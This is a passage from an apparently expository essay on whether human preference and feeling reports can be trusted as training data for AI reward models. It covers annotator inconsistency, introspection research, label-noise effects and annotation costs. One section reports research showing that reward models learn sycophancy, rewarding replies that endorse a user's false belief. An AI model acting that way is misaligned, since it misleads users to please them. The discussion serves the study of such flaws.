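That person was not typical. In 69 of the 200 cases, participants gave reasons that fitted the reply they had originally chosen, which suggests they still had some memory of it. In 42 cases they clearly defended the reply they had rejected, and in another 71 they wrote something too vague to match to either. When a questionnaire asked about the switches afterwards, nine people who hadn't objected to any of them described what had happened, so some participants probably noticed something odd and carried on.

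Wu's experiment casts more doubt on people's explanations than on their choices. Participants chose only once, and in ordinary annotation the developer records the original choice without switching anything. The page also showed only one reply, while professional annotation tools often keep both on screen, and paid annotators with more training might do better. AI models did most of the sorting of explanations into categories. Still, a developer who asks people to explain their choices may get reasons they made up afterwards.

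The participants may also not have cared much about these replies. They agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, barely better than chance. Wu notes that in an earlier experiment on moral attitudes, people noticed between a third and a half of the switches. People may hold a position more firmly when they already care about the subject.

### Strong and slight preferences

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a small retest in which participants had good reason to care, because they compared replies to questions they had really asked ChatGPT. One reply in each pair drew on stored information about them, and the other didn't. They could say that either reply was much better or slightly better, or that the two were about the same.

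Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same reply 68% of the time. When they had called a reply much better, they preferred it again in 34 of 46 cases (74%). When they had called it slightly better, they did so in 17 of 29 (59%). The researchers then used only the strong preferences to test their models.

Stronger preferences should be more stable, but with ten people and 75 comparisons, a gap this size could easily be due to chance. Some of the changes may also be small, because moving from "slightly better" to "about the same" counts as a change. Perhaps more surprisingly, about a quarter of the strong preferences changed within three days, even though the replies concerned the participants' own lives and the researchers had picked pairs with substantial differences.

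These participants were not necessarily less consistent than those who chose between kidney patients, because the two studies measured consistency differently. Keswani and colleagues counted departures from a person's usual answer, while this retest compared one answer with another. Someone who departs from their usual answer 20% of the time will give the same answer on two occasions 68% of the time, so the hardest kidney cases and the chatbot replies may have produced similar levels of inconsistency.

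### Whether the inconsistency matters

A defender of current methods could reply that reward models don't need perfectly consistent annotators. The Bradley-Terry model treats choices as partly random and implies that people change their answers more often when two options have similar scores, as Keswani and colleagues found. If someone picks A over B in 75% of contexts, they have a weak preference for A, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that developers can reasonably train on that preference.

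More elaborate versions of the model estimate each annotator's reliability. They can do this by measuring how often an annotator disagrees with everyone else, but this can make a person with unusual taste look careless. Repeated questions would help tell the two apart, since the person with unusual taste should give the same answer again. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest making 5% to 8% of each annotator's items repeats. They also argue that no single model of random error can cover both someone who has no opinion and someone whose opinion changes with the wording.

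Another reply is that individual errors average out. *LLMAdBench* (2026) provides good evidence for this. Its annotators compared different ways of placing advertisements in a chatbot's answers. The paper repeatedly split the data into random halves and estimated the group's preferences from each half. The reliability was about 0.97, where 1 means perfect agreement between the halves, so the group's preferences were very stable even if individual annotators were erratic.

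In PluriHarms, averaging worked in one case and failed in another. Annotators rated two versions of a question about how security researchers look for weaknesses in an app. For 22% of them, the two ratings were more than 30 points apart, but the averages were almost the same, at 48 and 49. A similar share gave ratings that far apart on the two versions of the reactor request, but there the averages were 80 and 65. More annotators would not have closed that gap, because the wording had shifted people's ratings in the same direction. One version may really have been worse, since a single researcher judged the two equivalent. Splitting the data in half wouldn't reveal an effect of wording, because both halves would contain it.

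Averaging across people reveals only what the group prefers. A developer who wants an assistant to suit one user can't use other people's answers to cancel out that user's inconsistency.

The simplest explanation is that annotators weren't paying attention, which is surely true of some. In PRISM, one person gave the same reply, which merely repeated the user's words, a score of 91 on one occasion and 50 on another. Ghafouri and colleagues respond that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks. The participants in the kidney study had also passed such checks, but the checks were very easy. In one, even someone skimming could notice that a patient would gain no years of life from the transplant and was certain to reject the kidney.

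The pattern of mistakes is better evidence against inattention. Bored people should make mistakes on easy and hard cases alike, and their quick answers should be less reliable than their slow ones. In the kidney study, people changed their answers more often on hard cases, and slower answers were, if anything, slightly less consistent. Inattention explains even less well why students who bet real money and heard their previous answers still contradicted themselves in a predictable direction. Paying annotators to concentrate would probably remove many random errors but leave most constructed preferences in place.

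### Which answers to trust

People seem to be most consistent when one option is clearly better by their own standards, or when they held a view before anyone asked. They can be consistent even on serious moral questions. When choosing which patient should get a kidney, people rarely changed their minds if nearly all the facts favoured one patient, but they struggled when they had to weigh several considerations against each other. Asking for a score out of 100 is pointless when there is almost nothing to judge, as with a greeting.

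People can also be consistent when they describe something in front of them. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two AI replies were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a delay with the order reversed. No rating moved by more than one point. Yet annotators often disagreed with each other about whether two replies were similar in meaning, perhaps because they understood the question differently. A person can give consistent answers without understanding the question as the developer intended.

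When developers can't run a retest, agreement between people is a rough substitute. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), a smaller forerunner of the kidney study, found that people were more consistent on the cases where they agreed with one another, and Keswani and colleagues saw the same pattern. Agreement varies a good deal by subject. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written reports. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.50 on law and 0.48 on science and technology, but only 0.37 on daily life and 0.35 on the arts. If lower agreement also means lower consistency in these comparisons, single answers about the arts deserve less trust. But agreement would also be low if people had settled and opposing tastes, and only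 a retest could distinguish the two explanations.

When a choice is close, a developer can ask the same person several times. If someone gives their usual answer 80% of the time, and each answer is independent of the last, the majority of three answers will match their usual answer about 90% of the time. Inconsistency also affects tests of AI systems that predict people's answers, because a system that always predicted the person's usual answer would look only 80% accurate when checked against single replies.

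Repeating a question won't help if the answer depends on the wording. The developer then has to word the question in several ways and, if the answers conflict, treat the person as undecided.

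## How well people report their own experience

Someone with firm, consistent preferences may still feel worse after getting what they prefer. Suppose Nadia asks a chatbot every night for news of a distant war. It offers her a short summary and a long one with witness accounts, and she always takes the long one. She then lies awake, and when a friend asks, she says reading it makes her feel awful.

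If a developer trains the chatbot on preference reports, it will give Nadia more long summaries, whereas training on experience reports will make them shorter or move them to the morning. Either target could be right. Nadia may believe that people ought to know what is happening in the war, and accept losing sleep to follow it. A system trained only to improve her mood would override that belief, and might hide bad news from her altogether. But she may also be reading out of habit and wish she could stop, and then training on her choices would make things worse.

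A person's reports of her experience can help only if she can tell how she feels, and psychologists have argued for decades about how well people can do that.

### Explaining a choice

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviews experiments in which people gave wrong explanations of their own behaviour. In one, 52 shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

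Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their choices. Someone who has to explain a choice looks for a plausible cause, much as an onlooker would. That would also explain the annotators who defended replies they had rejected. Nisbett and Wilson's conclusion is probably too sweeping, since critics who reanalysed a related experiment found that its participants had some access to their reasons.

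Nisbett and Wilson's conclusion is also about causes. They accepted that people know their current sensations, and know their own emotions better than an observer does. A shopper who was wrong about why she liked the stockings could still be right that she liked them.

### Describing the present moment

In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, Schwitzgebel (2008) argues that people make gross mistakes about their current experience, even when they reflect on it at length in good conditions. For example, many people believe they see a wide area clearly. They can test this by looking straight ahead while slowly moving a playing card inwards from the edge of their vision. The card usually gets surprisingly close to the centre before they can name it.

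His other examples include whether emotions are entirely bodily and whether thinking has a feel of its own, beyond images and feelings. In a summary of his work in Marginal Revolution's *We don't know our own conscious experience* (2007), he adds that people in the 1950s commonly believed they dreamed mainly in black and white. Popular opinion has since changed, and he thinks the earlier dreamers were wrong.

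Most of these mistakes concern the fine details of experience, which people rarely have to describe. Nadia may know that she is anxious without knowing whether her anxiety is entirely in her body. Schwitzgebel's argument is therefore a better reason to avoid subtle questions than to ignore the answers to simple ones. But some questions developers would like to ask are subtle, such as whether a user felt understood by a chatbot or just enjoyed its agreeing with them.

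### Felt and remembered pain

Most reports come after the event, so they also depend on memory. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues had 32 male students hold a hand in painfully cold water twice, using a different hand each time. The short trial lasted 60 seconds at 14°C. The long trial began the same way, but the student then kept his hand in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed by about one degree, which was still unpleasant. Apart from the hand used, those extra 30 seconds were the only planned difference, and the researchers varied the order of the trials and which hand was used for each.

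During each trial, the students turned a dial to rate their discomfort on a scale from 0 to 14. After 60 seconds, the average rating was 8.4 in the short trial and 8.3 in the long one. Over the last 30 seconds of the long trial, it fell by 2.65 points. The researchers then told the students to choose one of the two trials to repeat. Anyone trying to minimise pain would have picked the short trial, but 22 of the 32 students (69%) picked the long one. In a repeat of the experiment without the dial, 24 of 37 did the same.

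Kahneman and colleagues' explanation, based on a pattern they had also seen in other studies, is that people judge a past episode mainly by its worst moment and its end. If memory averaged the two, remembered discomfort would be about 8.4 for the short trial and about 7 for the long one. The students' choices fit this explanation. Of the 21 whose discomfort fell by at least two points at the end, 17 chose the long trial. The other 11, who felt little or no relief, split almost evenly. On average the students knew which trial had lasted longer, but this had little influence on their choice. Similarly, the length of a colonoscopy, which ranged from 4 to 69 minutes, had no significant effect on how bad patients later said it had been.

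The students' reports during the trials and their reports afterwards support different targets. Kahneman and colleagues call the choice of the long trial a mistake. They doubt that any student would have kept his hand in the water after the first minute if offered a towel. The choice could be defended because a memory lasts much longer than the extra 30 seconds, so a milder one might be worth some extra pain, but none of the students gave this reason.

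Kahneman and colleagues also imagine a doctor who could add a period of milder pain to the end of a procedure, only so that patients would remember it as less unpleasant. Most patients would presumably refuse if they had only heard it described, but those who had been through both versions would tend to choose the longer one. The researchers doubt that there is a simple way to decide which preference should count. Perrett (1999), in *Preferring more pain to less*, replies that the results pose no serious ethical dilemma.

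A rating at the end of a long chatbot session is also a report from memory. If the same pattern holds there, an hour of frustration that ends with a working program could get a better rating than ten dull minutes.

### Forecasts of feeling

When people state preferences among things they haven't tried, they are partly predicting how they will feel. Wilson and Gilbert's *Affective Forecasting* (2005) reports that people are good at predicting whether something will be pleasant or unpleasant, but tend to overestimate how strongly they will feel and for how long. In one study, college students predicted how happy they would be a year after a random draw put them in a desirable or an undesirable dormitory. They expected the draw to make a large difference, but a year later the two groups were almost equally happy.

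Wilson and Gilbert give two main reasons why people mispredict how an event will make them feel. People picture the event and forget everything else that will occupy them, such as deadlines and visits from friends. They also don't foresee how quickly they will explain the event to themselves and get used to it. This can lead them to choose what satisfies them less. For example, many people pay extra to buy clothes from a shop that allows returns, though they would be happier with clothes they couldn't return, because they would make the best of them.

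Some of the error may come from the way researchers ask. *Using emotion to guide decisions* describes work by Levine and colleagues, who found that people predict their feelings about an event better than they predict how they will feel in general. A student might correctly predict that a bad dormitory will annoy her whenever she thinks about it, and misjudge only how often she will think about it. The errors can also be modest. In one experiment in *Be optimistic or be cautious*, 42 people predicted how positive they would feel if someone accepted their offer about how to divide a reward. On average, they predicted 7.05 and reported 6.35 when it happened.

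To find out whether Nadia would be happier with short summaries, a developer should therefore give her a week of them and then ask. If asked beforehand, she may correctly predict whether she would be happier but misjudge by how much.

### Evidence that the reports mean something

People's reports of their own experience are moderately consistent over short periods, which suggests they are not mostly noise. For a 2008 paper, the economists Alan Krueger and David Schkade interviewed 229 women twice, two weeks apart. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one, the correlation between the two rounds was 0.59 for overall life satisfaction and 0.64 for a measure based on how the women said they had felt the previous day. Answers about facts like education or income are more consistent, but some of the inconsistency in the women's reports must be real change, because moods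 shift in that time.

Stable answers could still be meaningless, as they would be if everyone just had a favourite number. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, checked for this using surveys that had followed tens of thousands of people in Germany, the United Kingdom and Australia for decades. For each country, they tested whether a single satisfaction rating predicted if someone would move house, separate from a partner, change jobs or go to hospital by the following year. They compared the rating with a set of facts about the person, including income, education, marital status and number of children.

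The rating, a single number that people made up, predicted better than the facts from a long questionnaire in 9 of the 12 comparisons, though mostly by small margins. For separations in the United Kingdom, the model using the rating explained 19.2% of the variation and the model using the facts explained 18.0%. The relationship also held when Kaiser and Oswald compared the same person in different years, so gloomy people who give low ratings and move house a lot can't be the whole explanation.

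Kaiser and Oswald provide the best evidence that people can put their feelings into numbers, but their method tests reports against actions, so it works only where people act on how they feel. Nadia says that the long summaries make her feel awful, but she keeps reading them. Someone who judged her reports by her behaviour would conclude that she was fine. Developers would hope to learn about exactly this kind of disagreement from experience reports, and the method can't establish whether to believe her reports or her choices.

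### What a number out of ten means

Averaging people's ratings requires the further assumption that each step on the scale stands for the same difference in feeling. Suppose everyone in one town rates their happiness as 5 out of 10, while in another town half the people say 3 and half say 8. The second town has the higher average rating, at 5.5. But if the difference in feeling between 3 and 5 is larger than the difference between 5 and 8, people in the first town are happier on average.

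In *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, Bond and Lang (2019) argue that survey answers can almost never establish which of two groups is happier on average. Many surveys offer only three answers, and each covers a range of feeling. In an example from a 2016 draft of the paper, 20% of group A are "very happy" and 20% are "not too happy", while the figures for group B are 28% and 19%. Group B looks happier at both ends, but its answers are also more spread out. If happiness follows a bell curve in both groups, as researchers usually assume, the unhappiest 13% of group B are worse off than the unhappiest 13% of group A. A scale that gives enough weight to differences among very unhappy people would put group A ahead, and the answers don't rule that scale out. Bond and Lang used rescalings of this kind to reverse well-known findings in nine areas of happiness research. Their objection applies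 even if everyone reports their feelings perfectly.

One reply is to compare medians instead of averages, as Chen, Oparina and colleagues (2019) recommend in *Have Econometric Analyses of Happiness Data Been Futile*. The median is the happiness of the person in the middle of the ranking, and stretching the scale doesn't change who that person is. All nine findings still hold for medians. But the median can miss large changes among people far from the middle. If a chatbot made one user in ten miserable and didn't affect anyone else, the median would hardly move.

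In *Happy Times*, Liu and Netzer (2023) propose recording how long people take to answer survey questions. Someone delighted with life should choose "happy" faster than someone on the borderline, so response times can help distinguish people who gave the same answer. In a survey of about 8,000 people, the method worked well for satisfaction with work and social life, but only sometimes for overall happiness. It also worked only when questions had two possible answers. With three, it couldn't rank any of the groups.

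The most practical reply is to accept that the steps are unequal and measure how unequal they are. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, ran experiments on how people use scales and found only mild departures from equal steps. They then reanalysed more than 28,000 estimates from 73 economics papers on wellbeing. If any rescaling that keeps the answers in order is allowed, about 60% of the results can be reversed. With rescalings as mild as those in the experiments, the share falls to about 25%, which is still a lot. Precise estimates were much less likely to be reversed than imprecise ones. Comparisons of size, such as how much extra income would make up for losing a job, were fragile throughout.

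A developer could therefore use ratings to tell whether a change to a chatbot made people feel better, if the effect is clear. They would be a poor guide to how much extra enjoyment makes up for a given amount of anxiety.

### Being wrong about one's own pain

Philosophers call the special standing people have on their own minds "first-person authority". According to the Brains Blog, even the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who is famously sceptical about self-knowledge, grants people authority on what it is like to be them.

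People can be wrong about what is causing their pain and how to rate it. A man having a heart attack may feel it in his arm and think he has strained a muscle, and a doctor can correct him. He may rate a headache 9 out of 10, then have a kidney stone and decide that the headache was a 5. It is harder to see how he could be wrong about being in pain at all. Perhaps the best example is a frightened dental patient who cries out at the drill. The dentist explains that the nerve in that tooth is dead, and the patient decides that what he felt was vibration and fear. He may have been wrong at first, or the explanation may have changed how the drilling felt. The main evidence either way is what he said on the two occasions. A brain scan wouldn't settle the question, because researchers rely on people's reports to learn what scans mean.

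When a report of a present feeling is corrected, the correction usually comes from the same person, once they are calmer or have a clearer question to answer. According to a review of *Perplexities of Consciousness* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Schwitzgebel holds that a full science of the mind needs introspection, although it is unreliable. Developers likewise may have nothing better to appeal to than what people say about their feelings, but that doesn't make what people say accurate.

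Developers can at least ask the questions that people answer best. Nadia's chatbot could ask how she feels ten minutes after reading the news and again the next morning, but not why she reads it or how she expects to feel next month. If she is miserable at night and glad to be informed in the morning, both reports may be true, and better measurement won't determine which one the developer should train the chatbot on. The developer could show her both answers and let her decide, but her decision would also be a preference report, and it might depend on whether she made it at night or in the morning.

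## How errors in reports pass into a trained model

Annotators' mistakes reach a chatbot through the reward model, so the harm they do depends on how the reward model turns choices into scores. For two replies, A and B, the Bradley-Terry formula is:

probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap)), where gap = score of A − score of B

Here exp is the exponential function, and the whole expression is the logistic function. The formula also works in reverse. If 80% of people choose A, the gap is the natural logarithm of 0.8/0.2, which is 1.39.

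A developer trains a reward model on pairs of replies, each labeled with the annotator's choice. The model scores both replies, and the two scores give a probability for that choice. The penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability, so it is 0.11 when the probability is 90% and 2.30 when it is 10%. Training adjusts the model to make the total penalty as small as possible. If 80 out of 100 annotators choose reply A over reply B, the total is smallest when A's score is 1.39 higher than B's. Usually only one annotator sees each pair, so the model has to estimate this difference from choices between similar replies.

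### Random errors

Suppose 80% of annotators prefer A, but a share e of all annotators click the wrong reply by accident. A's recorded share is then e + (1 − 2e) × 0.8, because A loses some of its supporters' clicks and gains some from people who prefer B. If e is 0.2, about the rate at which people departed from their usual answer in the hardest kidney cases, the recorded share is 68% and the gap falls from 1.39 to 0.75.

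To detect that people prefer A, the developer has to distinguish A's share of the reports from 50%. Errors shrink that gap from 30 points to 18. The number of reports needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so the developer needs roughly 2.8 times as many.

| Share of labels flipped | Recorded share for A | Score gap | Reports needed, compared with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
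| 0% | 80% | 1.39 | 1 |
| 10% | 74% | 1.05 | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 68% | 0.75 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 62% | 0.49 | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 56% | 0.24 | 25 times |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | No number is enough |

A developer who knows the error rate can recover the true 80% by calculating (0.68 − 0.2) / 0.6. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, build this correction into the training penalty. The correction removes the distortion, but the developer still needs the extra reports. Developers rarely know the error rate, and Ray Chowdhury and colleagues suggest trying several values to see which works best.

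In experiments, as in the table, errors do little harm at first and a great deal as they approach half of the labels. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, used a large reward model to stand in for people's true preferences, so they knew the right answer for every pair. They then added errors to the labels and trained a small language model on them. With error rates below 30%, each further 10 percentage points of error reduced the trained model's win rate against its untrained version by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase reduced it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped when 45% of the labels were wrong.

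### Errors that favour one kind of reply

Collecting more reports doesn't correct errors that all favour the same kind of reply. Suppose annotators are exhausted for a fifth of their working hours, and exhaustion makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose a soothing reply over a practical one. The soothing reply's share of choices rises by 0.2 × 15, or 3 points, say from 50% to 53%.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) uses illustrative numbers to show how reinforcement learning can magnify a small bias. If raters prefer the soothing reply 53% of the time instead of 50%, the score gap between the two replies grows by only 0.12. In theory, full training then multiplies the chatbot's odds of writing the soothing reply by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from its earlier behaviour. If λ is 0.1, the factor is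 3.3, and a chatbot that would have written each reply half the time writes the soothing one 77% of the time. Real training usually stops short of this, and it magnifies genuine preferences in the same way.

Nobody has yet shown that exhausted or distressed annotators skew preference data like this. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk rely mainly on reports about content moderators, who do related work under similar conditions. There is better evidence that annotators favour replies that agree with the user. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove that a reward model can learn this bias even from unlimited data. They also tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user had suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On 30% to 40% of the questions, the replies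 that agreed with the user scored higher on average.

When Shapira and colleagues used a reward model to pick the best of several replies to those questions, choosing from more replies increased agreement with the user's mistake. On the other questions, it reduced agreement. Annotators may not be the only cause, since a reward model can't reliably reward a correction if the model hasn't learned the right answer. The proposed remedy is to subtract points from replies that endorse a false belief, but this works only if the developer knows about the bias and can detect it in a reply.

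### Swapping labels on purpose

Wu, who ran the experiment in which people defended replies they had rejected, also measured how wrong labels affect a reward model. Wu took 160,800 pairs of replies from a public Anthropic dataset and made five versions, with the labels swapped on 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 50% of the pairs. Wu then trained two kinds of reward model on each version, one with 86 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and one with 2 billion, and tested them on 8,552 other pairs with their original labels.

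The reward margin is the average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected replies. It halved when Wu swapped about 16% of the labels for the smaller model and about 33% for the larger one. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts a similar drop, since a gap based on 80% agreement should halve when 22% of labels are wrong. Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the chosen reply gets the higher score, changed much less. For the smaller model, it started at about two thirds and fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped and by 4.5 points with 30% swapped.

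Wu also used the reward models to select replies. A chatbot wrote 64 replies to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest from sets of up to 64. Wu then scored the picks with a reward model trained on the original labels. The benefit of selection shrank as Wu swapped more labels, and with 50% swapped, the selected replies were no better than randomly chosen ones. Even then, the reward model's own score for its picks kept rising as the sets got larger. This would happen even with random scores, because the highest of 64 numbers is usually larger than the highest of eight.

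The result at 50% is unsurprising, because labels that are wrong half the time contain no information. Wu also didn't use the reward models for full reinforcement learning, which might do more damage than selection.

Errors on close calls did more harm than errors on clear ones. When Wu swapped the 30% of labels with the smallest margins, the smaller model ranked 40% of test pairs differently from a model trained on the original labels, almost as many as when Wu swapped half of all labels at random. Swapping the 30% with the largest margins changed the ranking of only 23%.

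This finding may not apply to ordinary uncertainty. Wu reversed every close call, whereas an annotator who can't tell which of two replies is better will still pick the right one about half the time. Gao and colleagues tested random errors that were more common on close calls, and these did no more harm than errors spread evenly. Wu's result is therefore more relevant to biases that decide close calls than to annotators who guess. Reversing the clear cases also did surprisingly little damage, given that *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) reports that models learn more from clear pairs than from close ones. Wu doesn't explain how the experiment identified close pairs, so the discrepancy is hard to resolve.

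### Why accuracy can miss the damage

Accuracy depends only on which reply scores higher, and random errors shrink many score gaps without reversing them. Reversals can also offset each other, leaving accuracy almost unchanged. When Wu swapped 10% of the labels, the smaller model ranked 11.3% of test pairs differently, but its accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. About 6.1% of pairs must therefore have gone from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. Some of these changes would probably have happened without the swaps, because training the same model twice rarely gives identical results.

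The test labels contain errors too. If 15% of them are wrong, a real fall of 10 points in accuracy will look like a fall of 7. If the people who labelled the test pairs share a bias with those who labelled the training data, a model that learns the bias will look more accurate.

A smaller gap between scores isn't always harmful. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers commonly rescale scores before using them. If every gap had halved, doubling the scores would repair the damage. But random errors shrink large gaps proportionally more than small ones. With 20% of labels flipped, the gap for a preference that 99% of people share falls from 4.60 to 1.35, while the gap for one that 60% share falls from 0.41 to 0.24. The first gap was 11 times as large as the second and is now less than 6 times as large, and rescaling can't restore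 the original ratio.

Razin and colleagues also prove that training a chatbot can be extremely slow even when the reward model ranks every pair correctly. This happens if the reward model gives nearly the same score to all the replies that the chatbot is likely to write.

Accuracy is still useful for choosing between reward models. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.87 between reward models' scores on its benchmark and how well they select replies for other tasks. But those reward models differed in many ways, whereas Wu's differed only in their labels. Accuracy may therefore distinguish a good reward model from a bad one but miss a slight decline in the quality of a developer's labels.

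### Checks that could catch it

Wu found that a more sensitive comparison could detect the swapped labels. This test uses only the pairs that one model gets right and the other gets wrong, and checks whether one model is right on more of them than chance would explain. When it compared a model trained on swapped labels with one trained on the originals, it detected 10% corruption in 64% of attempts and 20% corruption in every attempt. Training five models on each set of labels and comparing the two groups also detected 10% corruption. But both methods need a set of labels known to be clean, which developers rarely have.

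Developers can also check whether a reward model is calibrated, meaning that people choose a reply about 80% of the time when the model gives it an 80% chance. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) reports that well-calibrated reward models also tend to be accurate, but that the two measures don't always agree. A calibration check won't reveal random errors if the test labels have them too. If errors in the training labels have taught a reward model to give a reply a 68% chance instead of 80%, it will look perfectly calibrated against other labels with the same error rate. To detect the problem, the developer has to test the model against answers from people who took more care.

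Software can search for suspicious labels, but its results are hard to interpret. Pan, Yang and colleagues used such a tool on several public datasets in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026). The tool flagged 3.6% of the labels in one dataset and 39% in the dataset that Wu used, though Wu puts that dataset's error rate at 10% to 15%. It may flag unusual tastes as mistakes, and it will probably miss a bias that most annotators share, because the biased labels will agree with each other.

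Sometimes a person has to read the data to find an error. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of ratings made by an AI model. Nobody noticed the bug until someone inspected the dataset by hand, months after its release. Correcting it changed the preferred reply in nearly half of the examples.

### How much people care

Even a correct label doesn't record how strongly the person prefers one reply. The Bradley-Terry gap measures only how reliably people choose one reply over the other. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, point out that nearly everyone would choose a reply without an obvious spelling mistake over the same reply with one. Nearly everyone would also choose accurate medical advice over dangerous advice. The formula gives both pairs the same large gap, though the second choice matters far more.

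This becomes a problem when training has to trade one improvement for another. Suppose one version of a chatbot gives safer medical advice and another spells better. Two developers could make the same choice for every pair of replies but want different versions, because one cares more about safety and the other about spelling. Any training method that used only their labels, which would be identical, would give both developers the same version, so one of them would not get the version they wanted. Whitfill and Slocum use a case like this to prove that no method can always find the preferred model from choices alone.

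To show how strong their preferences were, five hired annotators made more than 25,000 judgements of the most they would pay to get the better reply instead of the worse one, though they never actually paid. The annotators reported that this took about 6% to 10% longer than just choosing. In one case, the worse reply to a question about data structures consisted only of a spreadsheet error message, and the annotator valued the better reply at 6.34. In another, both replies explained the term "nuclear family" accurately, and the annotator valued the more formal one at 0.13.

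In a first experiment, annotators compared two imaginary models that differed on only three prompts, so they could say which model they preferred overall. A training method that used the amounts favoured the annotator's preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for a method that used only choices. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases. The result is good evidence that the amounts contain useful information, but the same annotators supplied the overall verdicts and may have reached them by adding up the amounts.

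Results from training a real chatbot were weaker. On a benchmark that compares replies with those of GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, the chatbot trained on amounts won 5.9% of comparisons and the one trained on choices won 3.8%. On new pairs, both methods favoured the reply that people preferred only about 51% of the time. When Whitfill and Slocum gave more weight to pairs with larger amounts, the method that used amounts scored 56.7%, against 52.8% for the method that used choices, but it did worse on pairs that differed mainly in style. A developer would want this result if style matters less, though with so few annotators it might not hold for other people.

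Amounts of money are also hard to compare between people. Whitfill and Slocum rescaled each annotator's answers to have the same spread, which stops someone who names large sums from dominating the data. But it also gives someone who cares a great deal about every reply the same weight as someone who hardly cares about any.

Other methods estimate the strength of a preference without asking annotators for an amount. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes using response times as a sign of strength, comparing each person's times only with their own other times because some people are always quick. This needs no extra work from annotators, but a quick answer can also come from someone who isn't reading. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) describes asking annotators which of two preferences is stronger, so they only have to make another choice.

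Training on the strength of preferences could make some errors less harmful, because people change their minds more often about slight preferences, which would get less weight. But asking people to state strength as an amount also allows larger mistakes. Whitfill and Slocum's training penalty is the square of the difference between the predicted and stated amounts. If an annotator types 60 instead of 6, and the model correctly predicts 6, that error adds as much to the penalty as 2,916 answers that are each off by 1.

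## What it costs to collect reports

Developers could catch many of these errors by asking each question several times, or by paying a second group of people to label a clean set of test pairs. Both require more paid hours. The price of a usable report also includes finding people, checking their work, replacing discarded answers, and covering the supplier's margin.

### One bill, item by item

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually complete account of the cost of human labels. Six people recruited through Prolific, a British platform for paid studies, judged whether 5,000 German TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants, at a total cost of £312 ($416). Prolific recommends paying participants at least £9 or $12 an hour.

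| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| 20-minute qualifying test | £18 |
| One-hour pilot | £54 |
| Three-hour main round | £162 |
| Platform fee | £78 |

In the main round, three people labelled each of 950 comments and one person labelled each of the other 3,800, so 1,900 of the 6,650 labels were repeat labels on the same comments. Only about 37% of the whole bill paid for first labels in this round.

The true cost was probably higher than £18. Hakimi and colleagues recruited eight people and kept six. Six people working 20 minutes at £9 an hour earn exactly £18, so the total seems to omit pay for the two who didn't qualify. It also excludes the work of writing the guidelines.

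The labels cost only about 8 cents per comment because the comments were short and each judgement took less than 12 seconds on average. Companies pay a larger fee than academics. Usercall's *Prolific Cost* puts the company fee at 42.8% of participants' pay, while Hakimi and colleagues paid a third.

### Prices per comparison

Published prices for a human comparison range from a few cents to more than $10, depending mostly on how much there is to read. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated $0.67 for a human choice between two summaries and $0.06 for an AI one. It calculated the human figure from Google Cloud's price per word, leaving out the cost of training annotators or hiring experts. *Scalable Ranked Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) assumed $0.05 for a choice between two images, or about $48,000 for 959,000 comparisons. *HRLAIF* (2024) gives a price of ¥6.3, roughly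 $0.90, for having three people judge a pair of chatbot replies.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts the 2026 cost of a human preference at about $1 or more per prompt, and sometimes above $10. A rating from a leading AI model costs less than a cent. Hakimi and colleagues paid about a tenth of a cent per AI label for the TikTok comments.

These figures cover different tasks, so they don't show whether human comparisons have become more expensive. But the gap between human and AI costs has widened, from about 11 to 1 in the 2023 estimate to at least 100 to 1 in the textbook's. According to the textbook, this is because the cost of human labour stays roughly constant while AI models get better at rating and cheaper to run.

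### What developers are buying

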